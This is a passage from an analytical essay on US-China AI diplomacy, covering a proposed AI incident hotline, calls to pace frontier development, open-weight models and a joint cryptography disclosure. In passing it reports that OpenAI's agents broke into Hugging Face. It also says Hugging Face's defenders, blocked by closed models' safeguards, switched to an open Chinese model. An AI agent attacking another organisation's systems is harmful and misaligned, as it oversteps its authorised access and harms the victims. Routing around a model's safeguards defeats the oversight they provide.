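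Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, is one of the former American officials who see the talks as a way to learn about China. Chow quotes her as arguing that without talks Washington would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Remarks like hers give Beijing another reason to say little.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue was established, that the next meeting might be in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the first dialogue had taken place (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly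 talking AI guardrails*). Neither side announced any exchange of test results.

Trump and Xi met in Washington the same day. Trump posted beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi, standing beside him a few hours later, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Both leaders could have been describing China's position accurately only if Xi thought that keeping AI under human control required no new rules.

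The proposed incident line would carry information about particular events, not about which country is ahead. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the two governments would need to accept that they share some vulnerabilities, but wouldn't need to trust each other first.

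They would still need a reason to believe the messages. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so a bare denial would change as little as Russia's warning did in 1914. Evidence such as the agents' instructions or a record of what they did would make a message more convincing, but it might also reveal how capable the model was. Earlier direct lines have also failed because nobody answered. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not get their Chinese counterparts to pick up.

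Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks an incident line is easily achievable but would do little to reduce competition. He notes that the plan leaves out the companies, which would often be the first to learn of an incident and would keep trying to gain an advantage.

Chinese writers often object less to safety talks than to what they see as the American purpose behind them. Xiao has criticised the idea of an "AI race" because it hides how much the two countries depend on each other to develop AI, and she argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports that Chinese state media accuse the United States of confusing AI safety with a blockade. Beijing has opposed measures that could stop it catching up, and Xi's main requests in Washington included looser chip controls.

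Chinese officials also have security fears. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and turn them into weapons. He seems to have drawn much the same conclusion from American progress as American officials have from China's. Both governments had evidence of what the other could do, but they could not learn from it what the other intended.

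### The campaign to slow the frontier

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development so that safety work could catch up. Eleven days later he and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

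Altman's statement also shows that the campaign lacks a way for companies to verify each other's restraint. Moonshot could not have matched OpenAI's earlier restraint if it didn't know about it, so Amodei's second step, verification, matters more than the promises in the first.

Pacing would also require agreement about the gap. Amodei wants both countries to move more slowly, but he wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the laggard paces itself only after it has caught up. A pact that preserved the present gap would require China to slow down while it was still behind, and Chinese officials might reasonably see it as a request to accept second place.

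China also has many companies that might have to agree to a pact. Gul contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, and a pact with DeepSeek and Moonshot would not bind the next company to emerge. The Chinese government could impose a limit on all of them, but then the Americans would have to trust that it was enforcing the limit.

Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not back Amodei and Altman either. Pakistan, which belongs to a new AI organisation that China founded in July with 29 countries, warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others. Roytburg points out that the extensive testing and verification the two executives propose would be easiest for a few rich companies, including their own.

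Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he feared control of AI by a few companies and countries more than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

His example matters for transparency because open weights make a race easier to observe but harder to slow. Anyone can test an open model, so releasing one shows rivals more of what its developer can do. But the developer can't withdraw the model if a danger appears later, and other companies can build on it even if the developer stops. A rule against open releases would make pacing easier to enforce but deprive the United States of its best information about Chinese AI.

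### Announcing a capability without the method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a capability of their unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

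They had good reason to hide the details, because an attacker could use them and a defender could repair the weakness only by replacing the algorithm everywhere. The companies' claim was harder to doubt than a bare announcement because they had changed their own plans, which costs money. Three days earlier, the American National Security Agency had also urged the most sensitive government networks to speed up the same change. After a briefing from the United States, the British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

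Britain could check the claim because the United States chose to share information with it, but China had only the public statements. From these, its government could infer that American companies had internal models capable of important new cryptographic work, but not how large the resulting advantage was or which Chinese systems were at risk. The announcement also created new uncertainty. Because the companies had told the American government first, a suspicious official in Beijing might wonder whether American spies could already exploit the weaknesses.

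The statement could also help rivals find the weaknesses. Researchers are more willing to spend months looking for a solution when they know one exists, and two separate discoveries suggest that finding it does not require exceptional luck. If Chinese laboratories are about seven months behind and nothing else slows them down, one of them might find the same weaknesses by the summer of 2027. Organisations that followed the companies' new timetable for switching would be protected by then, but those that waited for more details might not be.
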